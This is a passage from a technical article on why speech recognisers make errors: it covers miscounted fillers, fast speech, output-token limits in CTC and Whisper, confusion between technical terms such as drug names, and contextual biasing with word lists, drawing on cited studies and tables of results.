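The transcript shows 5.7 fillers per 100 words instead of 4, an overcount of 43%. The 93% success rate doesn't reflect this because it only measures the share of real fillers that the recogniser found. For a more fluent speaker with 1 filler per 100 words, the same recogniser would report 2.93, nearly three times the true rate. The first speaker uses fillers four times as often as the second, but only about twice as often in the transcripts. This matters in research discussions, where people may compare how hesitant the speakers sound.

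The rate of two false fillers per 100 words is an assumption, and the measured errors are mostly missed fillers. In Kim's meeting test, the improved transcripts contained 2,432 fillers, including 162 false ones, against 3,067 in the reference, an undercount of 21%. Qwen3-ASR on its own undercounted by 93%. If speech contains 4 fillers per 100 words and a recogniser misses 7% of them, its total is too high only if it also adds more than 0.28 false ones per 100 words. Anyone counting fillers should therefore measure both missed and false ones on a sample of their own recordings.

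### When the sound is the answer

Some sounds that look like fillers carry meaning. In English, "uh-huh" means yes and "uh-uh" means no. The two differ mainly in their intonation and in the weak "h" in the middle, which noise can easily hide. If a doctor asks about chest pain and the patient answers "uh-uh", transcribing it as "uh-huh" records a symptom the patient denied.

In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), the recogniser's most common substitution was to write a hesitation ("uh" or "um") as a reply such as "uh-huh" or "mhm". Human transcribers did this much less often. The study suggests that people use the context of the conversation to tell the sounds apart, since speakers say "um" to keep their turn and "uh-huh" to let the other person continue. The recogniser used the sound and its language model, but had no model of the conversation.

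Clean-up rules can make the same mistake after recognition. The standard scoring rules in Kim's test treat "mm", "hm", "ah" and "mhm" as fillers and keep only "uh huh" as a word. Kim counted only "uh" and "um", which lowered the number of fillers in the reference from 3,434 to 3,067. Software that deletes every sound on the standard list would also delete an "mhm" that answered a question.

Under the US federal courts' guidance, court reporters normally leave out "um"s, stutters and false starts to make the transcript readable, but must include them wherever leaving them out could change the meaning. They therefore keep a witness's "uh-uh" but usually drop an "um" before an answer. A verbatim recogniser includes "um"s that this rule would leave out, while a clean-up setting may delete sounds that were answers, because the software would have to work out from the question whether a sound was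 an answer.

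## Why does fast speech raise the error rate?

People who talk faster say "um" less often, but recognisers tend to get more of their other words wrong. Fast speech gives the software less audio for each word, and fast speakers often pronounce words differently. Some recognisers also have a fixed limit on how much text they can output per second of audio.

### Natural fast speech and sped-up recordings

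"Fast speech" can mean a person talking quickly or a recording that software has sped up. Researchers test recognisers on both, but they change the sounds in different ways.

When people speak faster, stressed syllables keep more of their length, while unstressed ones shrink or vanish, so "probably" becomes "probly" and "I don't know" becomes "dunno". Neighbouring sounds run into each other, and vowels drift towards a neutral "uh" because the tongue has no time to reach its usual position. Speakers differ in how much they do this. In their study of thirteen young British men, Wormald and Harrington contrast speakers who make the same movements more quickly, keeping every sound, with speakers who simplify sounds or leave them out.

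Software that speeds up a recording compresses all of it by the same factor, so every sound the speaker made is still there. The simplest method, resampling, works like playing a tape too fast. *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers Treated for Oral Cancer* (2026) explains that it changes the frequencies as well as the timing. At 1.5 times speed, a vowel resonance at 2,000 Hz moves to 3,000 Hz, and these resonances distinguish one vowel from another. The alternative, time stretching (also called tempo change), alters the duration but keeps the pitch. *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) treats the two as separate ways of altering training audio.

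Results on artificially sped-up recordings may not apply to people who naturally talk fast, and vice versa. A recogniser could do well on a recording played at 1.5 times speed and still fail on someone who drops half their syllables, because speeding up a recording removes no syllables. It could also do worse on the sped-up recording, because doubling the speed halves the length of even the brief burst of air in a "t", which a careful fast talker might preserve.

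Some of the errors on sped-up speech also come from the software that sped it up. *STSM-FiLM* (2025) compares several time-stretching methods on English and Mandarin speech, at speeds from half to double. Across that range, recognisers did better on the output of some methods than others.

### Measuring how fast someone talks

Words per second, the obvious measure of speaking speed, depends heavily on how many syllables the words have. "The patient takes ten milligrams of hydroxyzine" and "he said it was in the car" both have seven words, but the first has 13 syllables and the second has seven. At a steady 4.3 syllables a second, the first takes about three seconds and the second 1.6, which gives 2.3 words a second for the first and 4.3 for the second.

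Matthew Siegler of Carnegie Mellon University argued in 1995 that phones per second is a better measure of speech rate. It gives a long word more weight than a short one.

Someone who talks in quick bursts with long gaps can have an ordinary average speed. Wormald and Harrington therefore measured articulation rate, the speed of speech between pauses, and counted any silence longer than 250 milliseconds as a pause. They counted the syllables in each word's full pronunciation, including any the speaker dropped. For speakers who drop syllables, this gives a higher rate than counting only the sounds they produced, so figures from different studies are not always comparable.

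### What went wrong in older recognisers

In the 1990s, a recogniser contained a pronunciation dictionary, which listed the phones in each word, and an acoustic model, which scored how well each frame of sound matched each phone. Fast speech might have a different spectrum, so that the acoustic model no longer recognised the phones. Or fast speakers might shorten and omit phones, so that their words no longer matched the dictionary. In *Fast speakers in large vocabulary continuous speech recognition*, Mirghafori, Fosler and Morgan (1995) investigated both possibilities with two collections of read speech.

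Like other researchers, they found that recognisers made significantly more word errors on exceptionally fast speakers. They concluded that the changed spectrum and the shortened sounds both contributed significantly to these errors. They adapted the acoustic model to fast speech and gave the recogniser separate word models for fast speakers, which together removed about 16% of the word errors on those speakers.

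Speed also varies within a sentence, and a recogniser has trouble measuring it before it knows the words. Zheng, Franco and Stolcke (2003) avoided measuring it in *Modeling Word-Level Rate-of-Speech Variation in Large Vocabulary Conversational Speech Recognition*. Their recogniser, built at the research institute SRI, had several sets of acoustic and pronunciation models for different speeds and could choose the best-fitting set for each word. This lowered the word error rate (WER) on telephone conversations by 2.2 percentage points.

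The gain was 1.5 points over a stronger baseline whose dictionary already covered sounds that speakers merge or drop between words. Better pronunciations alone can therefore solve part of the problem. Letting the recogniser skip short phones gave a small further improvement.

Most current recognisers have no pronunciation dictionary. Their networks can learn that "probly" means "probably", but only if the training audio contains enough speech like that.

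### How many tokens fit into a second

Current designs also have a new problem, which is a limit on how many tokens they can write per second. A recogniser that uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC) can write at most one token for each position in its encoder's output, and the encoder shortens the audio to save computing time. The encoder in *Fast Conformer with Linearly Scalable Attention for Efficient Speech Recognition* (2023) merges every eight 10-millisecond frames into one, which leaves a position every 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 a second. *I-Parakeet* (2026) describes a CTC version of NVIDIA's Parakeet that reduces the frames by the same factor.

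A CTC recogniser with 12.5 output positions a second can write at most 12.5 tokens a second. English needs roughly 1.3 tokens a word, so even very fast speech, at 5 words a second, produces only about 6.5 tokens a second. If software doubles the speed of that recording, the recogniser needs to write about 13 tokens a second, so it must drop some words.

The table repeats this calculation for other speeds. The last column shows a limit in Whisper, which matters only when speech fills a whole 30-second window.

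| Speech | Tokens needed per second | CTC, one position per 80 ms (limit 12.5) | Whisper, full window (limit 7.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation, 2.5 words a second | 3.3 | fits | fits |
| Very fast talk, 5 words a second | 6.5 | fits | fits |
| The same talk at 1.5 times speed | 9.8 | fits | too many |
| The same talk at double speed | 13 | too many | too many |

A natural speaker would have to reach 9.6 words a second, or nearly 580 a minute, to hit the CTC limit, so the limit can't explain why recognisers make more errors on people who talk fast.

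The limit falls when words need more tokens. At two tokens a word, which is plausible for technical speech or a small token vocabulary, the limit is 6.25 words a second. A CTC recogniser also needs a blank between two identical tokens, so repeated words use extra positions. Pauses help because the limit applies to the whole recording and silence leaves positions free.

Even ordinary speech can be too fast for a model that outputs single characters. At 2.5 words a second and about six characters a word, including the space, English speech has about 15 characters a second. *On Compressing Sequences for Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2022) tested a small speech model cut down to 12.5 positions a second. Its WER was above 100% when it output characters and about 14% when it output pieces of words. This is why developers who shorten the audio eightfold pair CTC with word pieces.

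Accuracy can also fall before many recordings reach the limit. Google researchers measured this for voice search by training a very large CTC recogniser with one position every 160, 240 or 320 milliseconds (Wang, Prabhavalkar and colleagues, *Massive End-to-end Models for Short Search Queries*, 2023). Doubling the time per position halves the number of positions available for each word, as doubling the speed of the speech would. The table shows the WER on real voice searches, which last about four seconds, and on two sets of synthetic speech full of rare names.

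| Time per position | Voice searches | Map queries | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 ms | 4.3% | 13.7% | 12.7% |
| 240 ms | 4.2% | 13.8% | 17.3% |
| 320 ms | 5.0% | 14.0% | 26.4% |

At 320 milliseconds, only about 1% of the voice searches had more tokens than positions, yet the WER rose by 0.8 points. A larger token vocabulary, which shortens the output, did not help. The researchers conclude that such coarse timing doesn't suit CTC, which predicts the token at each position independently of the others. The news result is harder to interpret because those recordings average ten seconds, and the researchers suspect that the models performed poorly on audio longer than their training examples.

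### What limits transducers and Whisper instead

The CTC limit does not apply to transducers, which can write several tokens at one position. In the Google study, the transducer lost little accuracy with only one position every 640 milliseconds. That is about 1.6 positions a second, fewer than the number of words per second in ordinary speech.

Whisper's decoder can also write any number of tokens for a given stretch of sound, but the software caps the number for each window of up to 30 seconds. According to *DecodingOptions*, a documentation page for the software, the default cap is half of the model's text context. The context is 448 tokens, so the cap is 224, or 7.5 tokens (about 5.7 words) a second over a full window. Very fast talk at double speed would need 390 tokens for a full window, so the decoder would stop after 57% of them.

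Whether the words beyond the cap are lost depends on the program running the model. Whisper also writes time markers, which count towards the cap. A program can restart from the last marker and recover the missing words, but one that moves on to the next 30 seconds loses them. Shorter clips avoid the problem because a ten-second clip has the same 224-token cap for less speech.

Both designs lose acoustic detail when speech is fast. At about 12 phones a second, a phone lasts 80 milliseconds on average, so an encoder with 80-millisecond positions has about one position per phone. At double speed, each position has to represent about two. Whisper's encoder has a position every 20 milliseconds, but Whisper measures the sound in 25-millisecond frames, so a very short consonant blurs into the vowels on either side. The language prior then has more influence on the result, as it does in noise.

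### Are fast talkers the worst recognised?

Tests on natural speech show a fairly weak link between speed and errors. Wepner and colleagues compared 54 listeners with nine recognisers on Austrian German conversation and measured articulation rate in phones per second. The recognisers got 19.3% of the words wrong on average and the listeners 9.2%. The correlation between articulation rate and word error rate was 0.23 for the recognisers and 0.11 for the listeners. Squaring these figures shows that articulation rate could account for about 5% of the variation in the recognisers' errors and 1% in the listeners'. Even so, it was more strongly linked to errors than the number of words or the length of the recording.

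Wepner and colleagues then pooled the results from people and recognisers and looked for the conditions that best separated correctly transcribed words from the others. Speed mattered for words in the middle of an utterance whose sentence structure was incomplete at the hesitation, if both neighbouring words were right. In utterances spoken at up to 12.3 phones a second, 2.8% of these words were wrong. In faster utterances, the figure was 4.7% for most words and 17.4% for the very shortest, though there were few of the latter. Word length also mattered at the start of such utterances, where 35.5% of words lasting 67 milliseconds or less were wrong, compared with 6.5% of longer ones.

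Much of the rise in errors with fast speech may therefore come from short words, which have the least sound to lose. However, all 46 utterances contained a hesitation, and the recognisers were versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 available in 2023, so newer models may perform better.

A person's average speaking rate is a poor predictor of their error rate, as the results for the thirteen British speakers show. Their average articulation rates ranged from 4.8 to 6.4 syllables a second, and CrisperWhisper's WER on their speech ranged from 3.06% to 32.39%. The two speakers with the most errors, called Matthew and Jake in the study, were the only ones above 6 syllables a second. But the best-recognised speaker, Nihal, spoke at 5.7, and Matthew, who was only about 5% faster at 6.0, had more than ten times Nihal's WER. The slowest speaker was also recognised well.

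Wormald and Harrington explain the gap by how the two men articulate. Nihal articulates very precisely, while Matthew articulates loosely, with missing or incomplete sounds, and often breaks off or repeats words. A third man, Andy, articulates as loosely as Matthew and was also among the three worst recognised. Jake's errors were mostly substitutions. Wormald and Harrington attribute many of them to features of his Bradford accent, such as a "the" shortened almost to nothing. These explanations are plausible but untested, since the study had thirteen speakers and one researcher judged their articulation by ear, but they fit the older finding that dropped and altered sounds cause errors, as short sounds do.

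Slow speech can also be hard to recognize. *Factors affecting ASR performance* (2026), a study of Indian languages, found that errors rose with speaking rate in several of them but fell in Hindi. It suggests that the slow Hindi recordings contained more hesitations or noise. People who speak slowly may be searching for words or speaking somewhere noisy, so speed may not be the only reason their error rates differ from those of fast speakers.

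### Does slowing speech down help?

An experiment can avoid this confusion by changing only the speed. Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues (2026) did this with a synthetic voice that can lengthen any sound, in *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing*. They used pairs of English words that differ in one vowel, such as "peel" and "pill". The vowel in "peel" is usually longer and also differs in quality. The voice spoke the words in sentences that gave no clue which word was meant, such as "she kept mentioning cot during the conversation".

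The baseline voice spoke faster than its default, at 0.75 times the normal duration. The other three versions lengthened some or all of the speech by a factor of 1.6, to 1.2 times the normal duration. In the test with people, 56 native French speakers picked which of four words they had heard. The table shows how often they picked the wrong word in sentences with a single test word.

| Version | Long-vowel words ("peel") | Short-vowel words ("pill") |
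|---|---|---|
| Fast throughout | 60.2% | 16.9% |
| Slow throughout | 37.6% | 29.7% |
| Every test word slowed | 29.5% | 28.9% |
| Only long-vowel words slowed | 29.5% | 16.9% |

To these listeners, a lengthened vowel sounded like "peel" even when the voice was saying "pill". Slowing all the speech therefore reduced their errors on "peel" but increased them on "pill". They did best when the voice slowed down only around the long-vowel words, but they rated the versions that also lengthened the short vowels as easier to understand.

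Whisper transcribed the same 32 sentences and 41 more. Slowing the speech throughout worked best, cutting Whisper's error rate on the test words from 21.4% to 16.4%, while the version that worked best for people barely improved on the baseline. Across complete sentences, Whisper's word error rate fell only from 17.1% to 16.0%.

Words outside the pair, such as "peak" for "peel", made up 28.6% of Whisper's errors at the fast speed and 68.4% when the speech was slow throughout. If these shares hold for all errors on test words, confusions within a pair fell from about 15 to 5 per 100 words, while other errors rose from about 6 to 11. Slowing the speech thus seems to have helped Whisper tell the vowels apart but led to more errors of other kinds.

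The improvement on test words was statistically significant only for sentences with one test word, and only just (p = 0.043). The synthesiser generated the slow speech, producing each sound at its new length. Stretching a real recording cannot recover a sound that the speaker left out. The study also compared fast speech with speech slower than the voice's default, so it doesn't show whether slowing normal-speed speech would help.

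Fast speech may raise the error rate partly because it differs from the speed of the training audio. *SiamCTC* (2026) tested HuBERT, an established speech model, on audiobook recordings at five speeds. HuBERT got 5.41% of phones (individual speech sounds) wrong at the original speed, 6.28% at 1.2 times speed and 6.52% at 0.8 times speed. It made more errors on the slowed recordings even though they gave it more time for every sound.

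Speeding up some parts of a recording more than others may raise the error rate less than speeding up all of it equally. *AI-Guided Learning* (2026) describes a tool for learners that uses a recogniser to help choose the playback speed of each part, and tests it on English audiobooks and on English read by Japanese speakers. The tool's output was about 1.3 times as fast as the originals, and wav2vec 2.0 made fewer errors on it than on recordings played at a constant 1.3 times speed. On the Japanese speakers, it also made fewer errors than at the original speed. But wav2vec 2.0 also guided the tool's choices, so the tool may have found speeds that suit that model but not other recognisers or people.

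Restoring a sped-up recording to its original speed is the sensible first step. This gives a CTC recogniser more positions for each word and Whisper more tokens, and it brings the speech closer to the speed of most training audio, though it adds no information. For a naturally fast speaker, it is worth slowing down a short sample and comparing the transcripts of both versions with the recording.

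### Training on speed-changed audio

Developers can instead train a recogniser on speech at more speeds. The usual method, speed perturbation, adds a copy of every recording at 0.9 times its original speed and another at 1.1 times. This triples the training audio without any new transcription, because the words are the same.

*Improving Code-Switching Speech Recognition with TTS Data Augmentation* (2026) compared speed perturbation with adding 300 hours of synthetic speech, using Whisper small and conversations that mix Mandarin and English. The error rates on two test sets were 13.4% and 19.2% with speed perturbation, and 12.6% and 18.7% with synthetic speech. The paper attributes the difference to the hundreds of new voices that synthetic speech adds, whereas changing the speed keeps the same speakers. It did not report errors separately for fast and slow talkers, so the result is weak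 evidence about fast speech in particular.

The same paper describes speed perturbation as leaving the shape of the spectrum largely intact, while the paper on oral cancer says it changes both timing and spectrum. Speed perturbation resamples the audio, which shifts every frequency, but at 1.1 times speed the shift is only 10%, so both descriptions are reasonable for the small changes developers normally use. At 1.5 times speed the frequency shift would matter, and a developer who wants the recogniser to learn about timing alone would need time stretching.

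SiamCTC directly trains the model to produce similar features for the same speech at different timings. Its phone error rate rose from 4.32% at the original speed to 4.7% at 1.2 times, while the ordinary HuBERT's rose from 5.41% to 6.28%. On the slowed recordings, SiamCTC's rate stayed below 4.6%. It made fewer errors than HuBERT at every speed, and its error rate rose less when the speed changed. *PAREDA* (2026), which tested recognisers on research discussions played at 1.5 times speed, also recommends training on audio with altered tempo as more promising than adding more accents.

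All these methods compress or stretch speech spoken at an ordinary pace, and the standard speed factors cover a narrow range. The fastest of the thirteen British men spoke a third faster than the slowest, while the usual copies differ in speed from the original by a tenth. More importantly, playing "probably" at 1.1 times speed never produces "probly". A recogniser can learn the shorter timing from altered audio, but it needs accurately transcribed recordings of fast talkers to learn which sounds people drop.

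## Why do technical terms turn into similar-sounding words?

Noise and fast speech make a speech recognizer rely more on its language prior, the learned probabilities of words and word sequences. This works against technical terms because they are rare in most training data.

Suppose a doctor dictates "hydroxyzine". The closest alternative is "hydralazine", which begins and ends with the same sounds. As an illustration, say the sound in a clear recording favours "hydroxyzine" by 20 to 1, while the prior favours "hydralazine" by 5 to 1. The combined odds are 20 ÷ 5, or 4 to 1, for the right word. If noise cuts the first ratio to 3 to 1, the combined odds become 5 to 3 for the wrong word.

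Fast speech has a similar effect. If each moment of sound contributed equally and independently, the ratio for a word would be the product of the ratios for its parts. Halving the word's length would reduce a ratio of 20 to 1 to its square root, about 4.5 to 1, which is slightly too low to outweigh the prior. The table shows what happens to each drug name under the same conditions.

| Recording | Sound favours the spoken word by | Doctor says "hydroxyzine" | Doctor says "hydralazine" |
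|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20 to 1 | right, 4 to 1 | right, 100 to 1 |
| Double speed | 4.5 to 1 | wrong, 5 to 4.5 | right, 22 to 1 |
| Noisy | 3 to 1 | wrong, 5 to 3 | right, 15 to 1 |

The recogniser always correctly transcribes the word that the prior favours, even with no useful audio, but it needs clear audio to transcribe the rarer word correctly.

The prior also depends on the surrounding words. The phrase "ten milligrams of" makes both drugs likely without favoring either, but an earlier mention of itching, which hydroxyzine treats, could reverse the 5 to 1 odds.

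Slips of the tongue show how strong this effect can be even in good recordings, because what the speaker says differs from what the context suggests. Alderete, Hui and Mohan (2025), in *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors*, checked how WhisperX transcribed 5,300 slips from podcasts. When a speaker got a sound wrong within a word, WhisperX wrote the intended word 81% of the time and the slip itself 2% of the time. When a speaker used the wrong word altogether, such as "username" for "password", it wrote the intended word 43% of the time and the spoken one 31% of the time.

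The 43% overstates the effect of context, because some speakers corrected themselves and so said the intended word too. A program also sorted the outcomes, and was right about 85% of the time in a spot check. The 81% is stronger evidence of the effect. Restoring a mispronounced word is usually what a reader wants, but the same tendency causes errors when the speaker meant the unusual word.

### Homophones, near-homophones, split words and names

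In their study of thirteen young British men, Harrington and colleagues compared each word that CrisperWhisper got wrong with the word the speaker had said. Of the substitutions, 4.8% sounded identical to the original, 63.7% sounded similar and 31.5% bore little or no resemblance to it. The table gives examples of four kinds of confusion. All come from that study except the thyroid example, which comes from *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function*, in which one speaker read surgical case reports to commercial transcription systems.

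| Kind | Spoken | Written | What could prevent the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homophone | brakes | breaks | context only |
| Near-homophone | hypothyroidism | hyperthyroidism | one clear syllable |
| Rare word split into common ones | Gurmukhi | good monkey | a higher prior for the rare word |
| Name | Bradford | Brazil | clear sound, or a higher prior for the name |

Homophones sound the same, so the audio always fits both words equally well and a better microphone cannot help. Near-homophones differ in a small part of the word, which noise can hide. For example, hypothyroidism (an underactive thyroid) and hyperthyroidism (an overactive thyroid) both fit naturally into a patient's history, so context rarely corrects the mistake.

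Rare words split into common ones because a recogniser builds them from several tokens. "Gurmukhi", the script used for Punjabi, has no common token of its own, so at each step the decoder chooses between a fragment of the word and whole common words that sound roughly right. Once it has written "good", "monkey" is a more likely continuation than the rest of "Gurmukhi". Similarly, the town of Barnoldswick became "battles were considered". Some recognisers instead spell out the sound as a non-word, such as "citeva" for the company Cytiva (*RECOVER*, 2026). Such a misspelling is easier to notice than a real word in the wrong place.

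A recogniser can get a name wrong even if it transcribes it correctly at other times. CrisperWhisper wrote "Bradford" correctly 12 times out of 16, "Leicester" 8 times out of 13 and "Gurdwara", a Sikh place of worship, once in three attempts. A scoping review, *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, reports that systems almost never transcribed the heart drug "metoprolol succinate" correctly, but they also often got "Sandy" and "Pennsylvania" wrong.

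*Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026) describes a voice service for farmers in three languages. Names of crops, fertilisers and chemicals were the largest group of farming words it misrecognised. Replacing a word with a sound-alike that had another meaning nearly always changed the farmer's question, while a different spelling of the same word almost never did. The developers had to judge each pair individually, because similarity in sound does not show how much harm a swap does.

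### Which words are hardest?

Most misheard words are not technical. Of the substitutions counted by Harrington and colleagues, 17.3% involved pronouns, 13.7% nouns, 13.1% verbs and 7.4% proper nouns. These are shares of the errors, not error rates, and pronouns are so common in conversation that they would make up a large share even if the recogniser usually got them right. Pronouns are also short and often reduced to a single weak vowel. Of the substitutions, 88.5% lost the original meaning, and 26.5% lost it while still making sense and sounding like the original.

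The classic study of this question is *Which words are hard to recognize?* by Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning (2010). They analysed the errors that two leading recognisers from 2004, with word error rates of 18.8% and 17.0%, made on telephone conversations between 144 speakers. Many possible causes of error occur together (rare words tend to be long, for example), so the researchers fitted a statistical model to estimate the effect of each cause while holding the others constant.

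Improbable words were much harder to recognise. A word's overall frequency and its probability given the two preceding words each had a strong effect independently, though the effect of probability given the preceding words was stronger. The number of similar-sounding words had very little effect, which surprised the researchers because people recognise isolated words less well when many others sound like them.

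Goldwater and colleagues found that some words, including "ask" and "asked", "than" and "and", and "him" and "them", went wrong more often than their model predicted. Their explanation is that these words form "doubly confusable pairs", which are close in both sound and probability. Context usually rules out a similar-sounding word, but "they ask him" and "they asked him" are equally good sentences. Hydroxyzine and hydralazine are similarly hard to tell apart after "ten milligrams of", and a prior that favours one makes the other even harder to recognise.

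These recognisers had a separate language model and a fixed vocabulary, and the study left out 145 spoken words outside that vocabulary. Technical terms were probably among them. A current recogniser can write any word by joining tokens, so it can transcribe a term that isn't in a dictionary, although it is unlikely to.

Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, tested wav2vec 2.0 with and without a separate language model that predicted each word from the previous four. They used interviews recorded in Washington, DC, in the late 1960s and looked at words whose endings speakers often shorten, such as "cold", which sounds like "coal" without its "d". They define a word's neighbours as words that differ from it by one phone.

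| | Without language model | With language model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors on these words | 12,734 | 8,283 | −35% |
| Errors that produced a neighbour | 1,006 (7.9%) | 277 (3.3%) | −72% |
| Other errors | 11,728 | 8,006 | −32% |

The language model was far better at removing neighbour errors than other errors, which supports the idea that a recogniser without one relies more on sound and less on context. This fits the weak neighbour effect in the 2010 study, where both recognisers had strong language models. But the researchers inferred the role of context from the drop in errors and did not measure how predictable each word was. They also trained the language model on transcripts that included the test interviews, which probably exaggerates its benefit. A model trained on other text could cause the recogniser to replace an unfamiliar term with a common word that sounds similar.

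### Why wrong names barely change the error rate

In their dictation study, Mansoor and colleagues scored the names of people, products and apps separately. These made up 183 of the 10,776 words in the English messages, or 1.7%. Deepgram had the largest gap, 9.7 points, getting 81.4% of the words in names right and 91.1% of the others. Because names are so rare, this gap adds only about 0.2 points to Deepgram's WER, and a system could get many more names wrong without dropping in a ranking.

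Every system did worse on names than on other words, but after a correction for 13 comparisons, only the gap for Deepgram, which was run without its custom vocabulary option, was clearly more than chance. On the quiet recordings alone, Deepgram's gap fell to 6.4 points and was no longer clearly more than chance, while Whisper's and Qwen's fell from 6.5 points to under 2. Much of the difficulty with names therefore comes from the whispered messages and those read with a fan running, as expected if systems rely more on their prior when the sound is unclear. However, those messages contain only 60 name words, and the names differ from those in the quiet messages, so the names may have been harder.

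### Tests on specialist vocabulary

Because errors on rare words barely affect WER, researchers have started to score specialist terms separately. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) uses a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. The software deletes all other words from both the transcript and the reference, then calculates WER on what remains. It treats a phrase as one unit, so writing "insulin lispro" for "insulin glargine" earns no credit for "insulin".

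Behling tested three recognisers on two collections of speech. Medical terms make up 11.6% of the words in the first, an EkaCare collection of accented English with real drug names, and 2.7% in the second, which contains the doctors' side of 57 mock consultations. One recogniser, MedASR, is a Google model trained on about 5,000 hours of doctors' dictation. The other two are small general-purpose recognisers.

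| Recogniser | EkaCare, all words | EkaCare, medical terms | Consultations, all words | Consultations, medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshine base | 22.3% | 30.6% | 20.2% | 25.2% |
| Whisper base.en | 23.0% | 30.8% | 19.1% | 23.4% |
| MedASR | 17.9% | 18.6% | 42.8% | 24.5% |

The general-purpose models did worse on medical terms than on speech as a whole, by about 8 points on the EkaCare recordings and 4 to 5 on the consultations. The list of medical terms used for scoring is Canadian and contains only about a fifth of the medical expressions that people marked in the EkaCare recordings, so the scores cover a limited vocabulary. When Behling replaced the list with a program that finds chemicals and diseases automatically, the error rates changed but no clear ranking reversed.

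Compressing a model to save memory can also increase errors more on specialist words than on other words. Storing Moonshine with 4-bit numbers raised its WER by 1.8 points on the EkaCare recordings, but by 3.8 points on their medical terms. On the consultations, errors increased less on medical terms than on other words.

Larger models also have trouble with specialist terms. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) tested recognisers for breast-cancer team meetings. Whisper large v3 recovered 56% of selected clinical phrases, Amazon's medical transcription service 59% and NVIDIA's Parakeet 52%. But Parakeet had the lowest WER of the open models, so choosing by WER would have meant losing more of the phrases that matter to the doctors.

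*MedAstra* (2026) reports results on a test of easily confused medical terms. Ordinary transcripts got 71.6% of the terms right and recovered 58.9% of the rare ones. An existing correction method raised these figures to 82.4% and 71.6%. MedAstra's method reached 89.6% and 81.9%, still missing almost one rare term in five.

An LLM's training text probably contains most technical terms many times, but it does not teach a recogniser built on that LLM what the terms sound like. *ContextASR-Bench* (2025), a test with more than 40,000 items full of technical terms and names, was prompted by the observation that LLM-based recognisers had no overwhelming advantage over conventional ones.

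### Giving the recogniser a list of terms

A user who knows which terms are coming can give them to the recogniser, a method called contextual biasing. The simplest version raises the score of each listed word. In the noisy example, the odds were 5 to 3 in favour of the other word. Multiplying the score for "hydroxyzine" by ten changes the odds to 6 to 1 in its favour (3 × 10 ÷ 5).

The bonus also applies when the doctor says a different word. If the doctor says "hydralazine" in the same noise, the sound and the prior together favour it by 15 to 1, which the bonus cuts to 1.5 to 1. With slightly more noise, the recogniser would write "hydroxyzine" instead. If the list contains both drugs, the two bonuses cancel out and the original problem returns. A list therefore works best for terms that sound like ordinary words.

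Newer methods train the network to use the list of terms. *How to Recognize New Words* (Huber and Waibel, 2026) compared two such methods added to Whisper large v2. In one, Whisper picks the most relevant entry, or none, at each step. In the other, each entry becomes a single new token, so Whisper can write a long term in one step instead of assembling it from fragments. The paper also tested three LLM-based recognisers that received the terms in their prompt.

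The table shows the error rate on rare words in company earnings calls and English YouTube videos. The recognisers had no word list, a list of exactly the rare words in each clip, or that list plus 250 irrelevant words.

| Recogniser | Calls: no list | Calls: exact list | Calls: 250 extra words | YouTube: no list | YouTube: exact list | YouTube: 250 extra words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, searches the list | 18.7% | 11.7% | 11.9% | 48.1% | 16.9% | 17.2% |
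| Whisper, list as new tokens | 18.7% | 9.8% | 11.2% | 48.1% | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 21.6% | 11.3% | 15.7% | 56.8% | 24.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 30.8% | 13.1% | 18.4% | 51.6% | 5.1% | 27.0% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 24.6% | 9.4% | 16.4% | 60.2% | 4.2% | 27.9% |

An exact list helped every system a lot, but the three LLM recognisers lost much of the benefit when the list grew. They also did better on words listed near the start of the prompt. On read speech, Qwen3-Omni remained the best even with 250 extra words on the list.

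For the two Whisper methods, irrelevant words on the list did the most harm when the right word was missing. With 250 irrelevant words and no correct entry, the new-token method raised the error rate on rare words in earnings calls from 18.7% to 29.0%. Most of the new errors were words from the list that nobody had said. The other method, which had the option of choosing no entry, did better, at 22.0%. For the LLM recognisers, irrelevant words did harm when the right word was on the list, but made no significant difference to error rates on rare words when it was missing.

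These results are also better than a user could expect in everyday use. The lists contained every rare word in the clip, and their irrelevant words were chosen at random rather than for sounding similar, so the test barely measures confusion between pairs such as hydroxyzine and hydralazine. Other evaluations also use unusually complete lists. *Training-Free Contextual ASR via SpeechLLM-Based Error-Aware Selective Retrieval* (2026), which covers medical, air-traffic and financial speech, builds its dictionaries from the reference transcripts, keeping words that occur at most once per million in general speech collections. These dictionaries therefore include some terms that a doctor preparing a list in advance would miss.

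Shorter lists reduce the problem. In *CMT-LLM* (2025), which deals with several people talking, lists of more than about 300 words gave a higher overall WER than no list. Huber and Waibel used Qwen3-Omni to check whether each listed word occurred in the clip, and removed the words it judged absent. This kept 94 to 99% of the right words and cut VibeVoice's error rate on earnings calls with 250 extra words from 16.4% to 12.1%, but it requires a large model to check every listed word for every clip.

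Developers can also train a model not to output listed words that weren't spoken. *Contextual Biasing for LLM-Based ASR with Hotword Retrieval and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts irrelevant words in the training prompts and rewards the model when a listed word appears in both its output and the reference transcript, or in neither.

### Training on the field's own speech

Training a recogniser on recordings from a field, either from scratch or by fine-tuning an existing model, teaches it how people pronounce the field's terms and makes those terms more probable. Wu, Variani and colleagues (2026) report in *MedASR* that Google's dictation model had a word error rate 58% lower than Whisper large v3's on a medical set called Eye Gaze, although MedASR has only 105 million parameters and Whisper large about 1.5 billion.

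In Behling's results, MedASR got 42.8% of all words wrong on the mock consultations, about twice the rate of the general-purpose models, and was no better than they were on the medical terms. MedASR was trained on doctors' dictation, and doctors use different words and sentences when they talk with patients. Transcribing consultations therefore requires training on recordings of consultations, which are harder to obtain because they contain patients' private information.

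A model trained on specialist speech can still confuse terms within the field. If doctors prescribe one drug ten times as often as another that sounds almost the same, the model learns that imbalance and may transcribe the rarer name as the common one.

### Correcting the transcript with a language model

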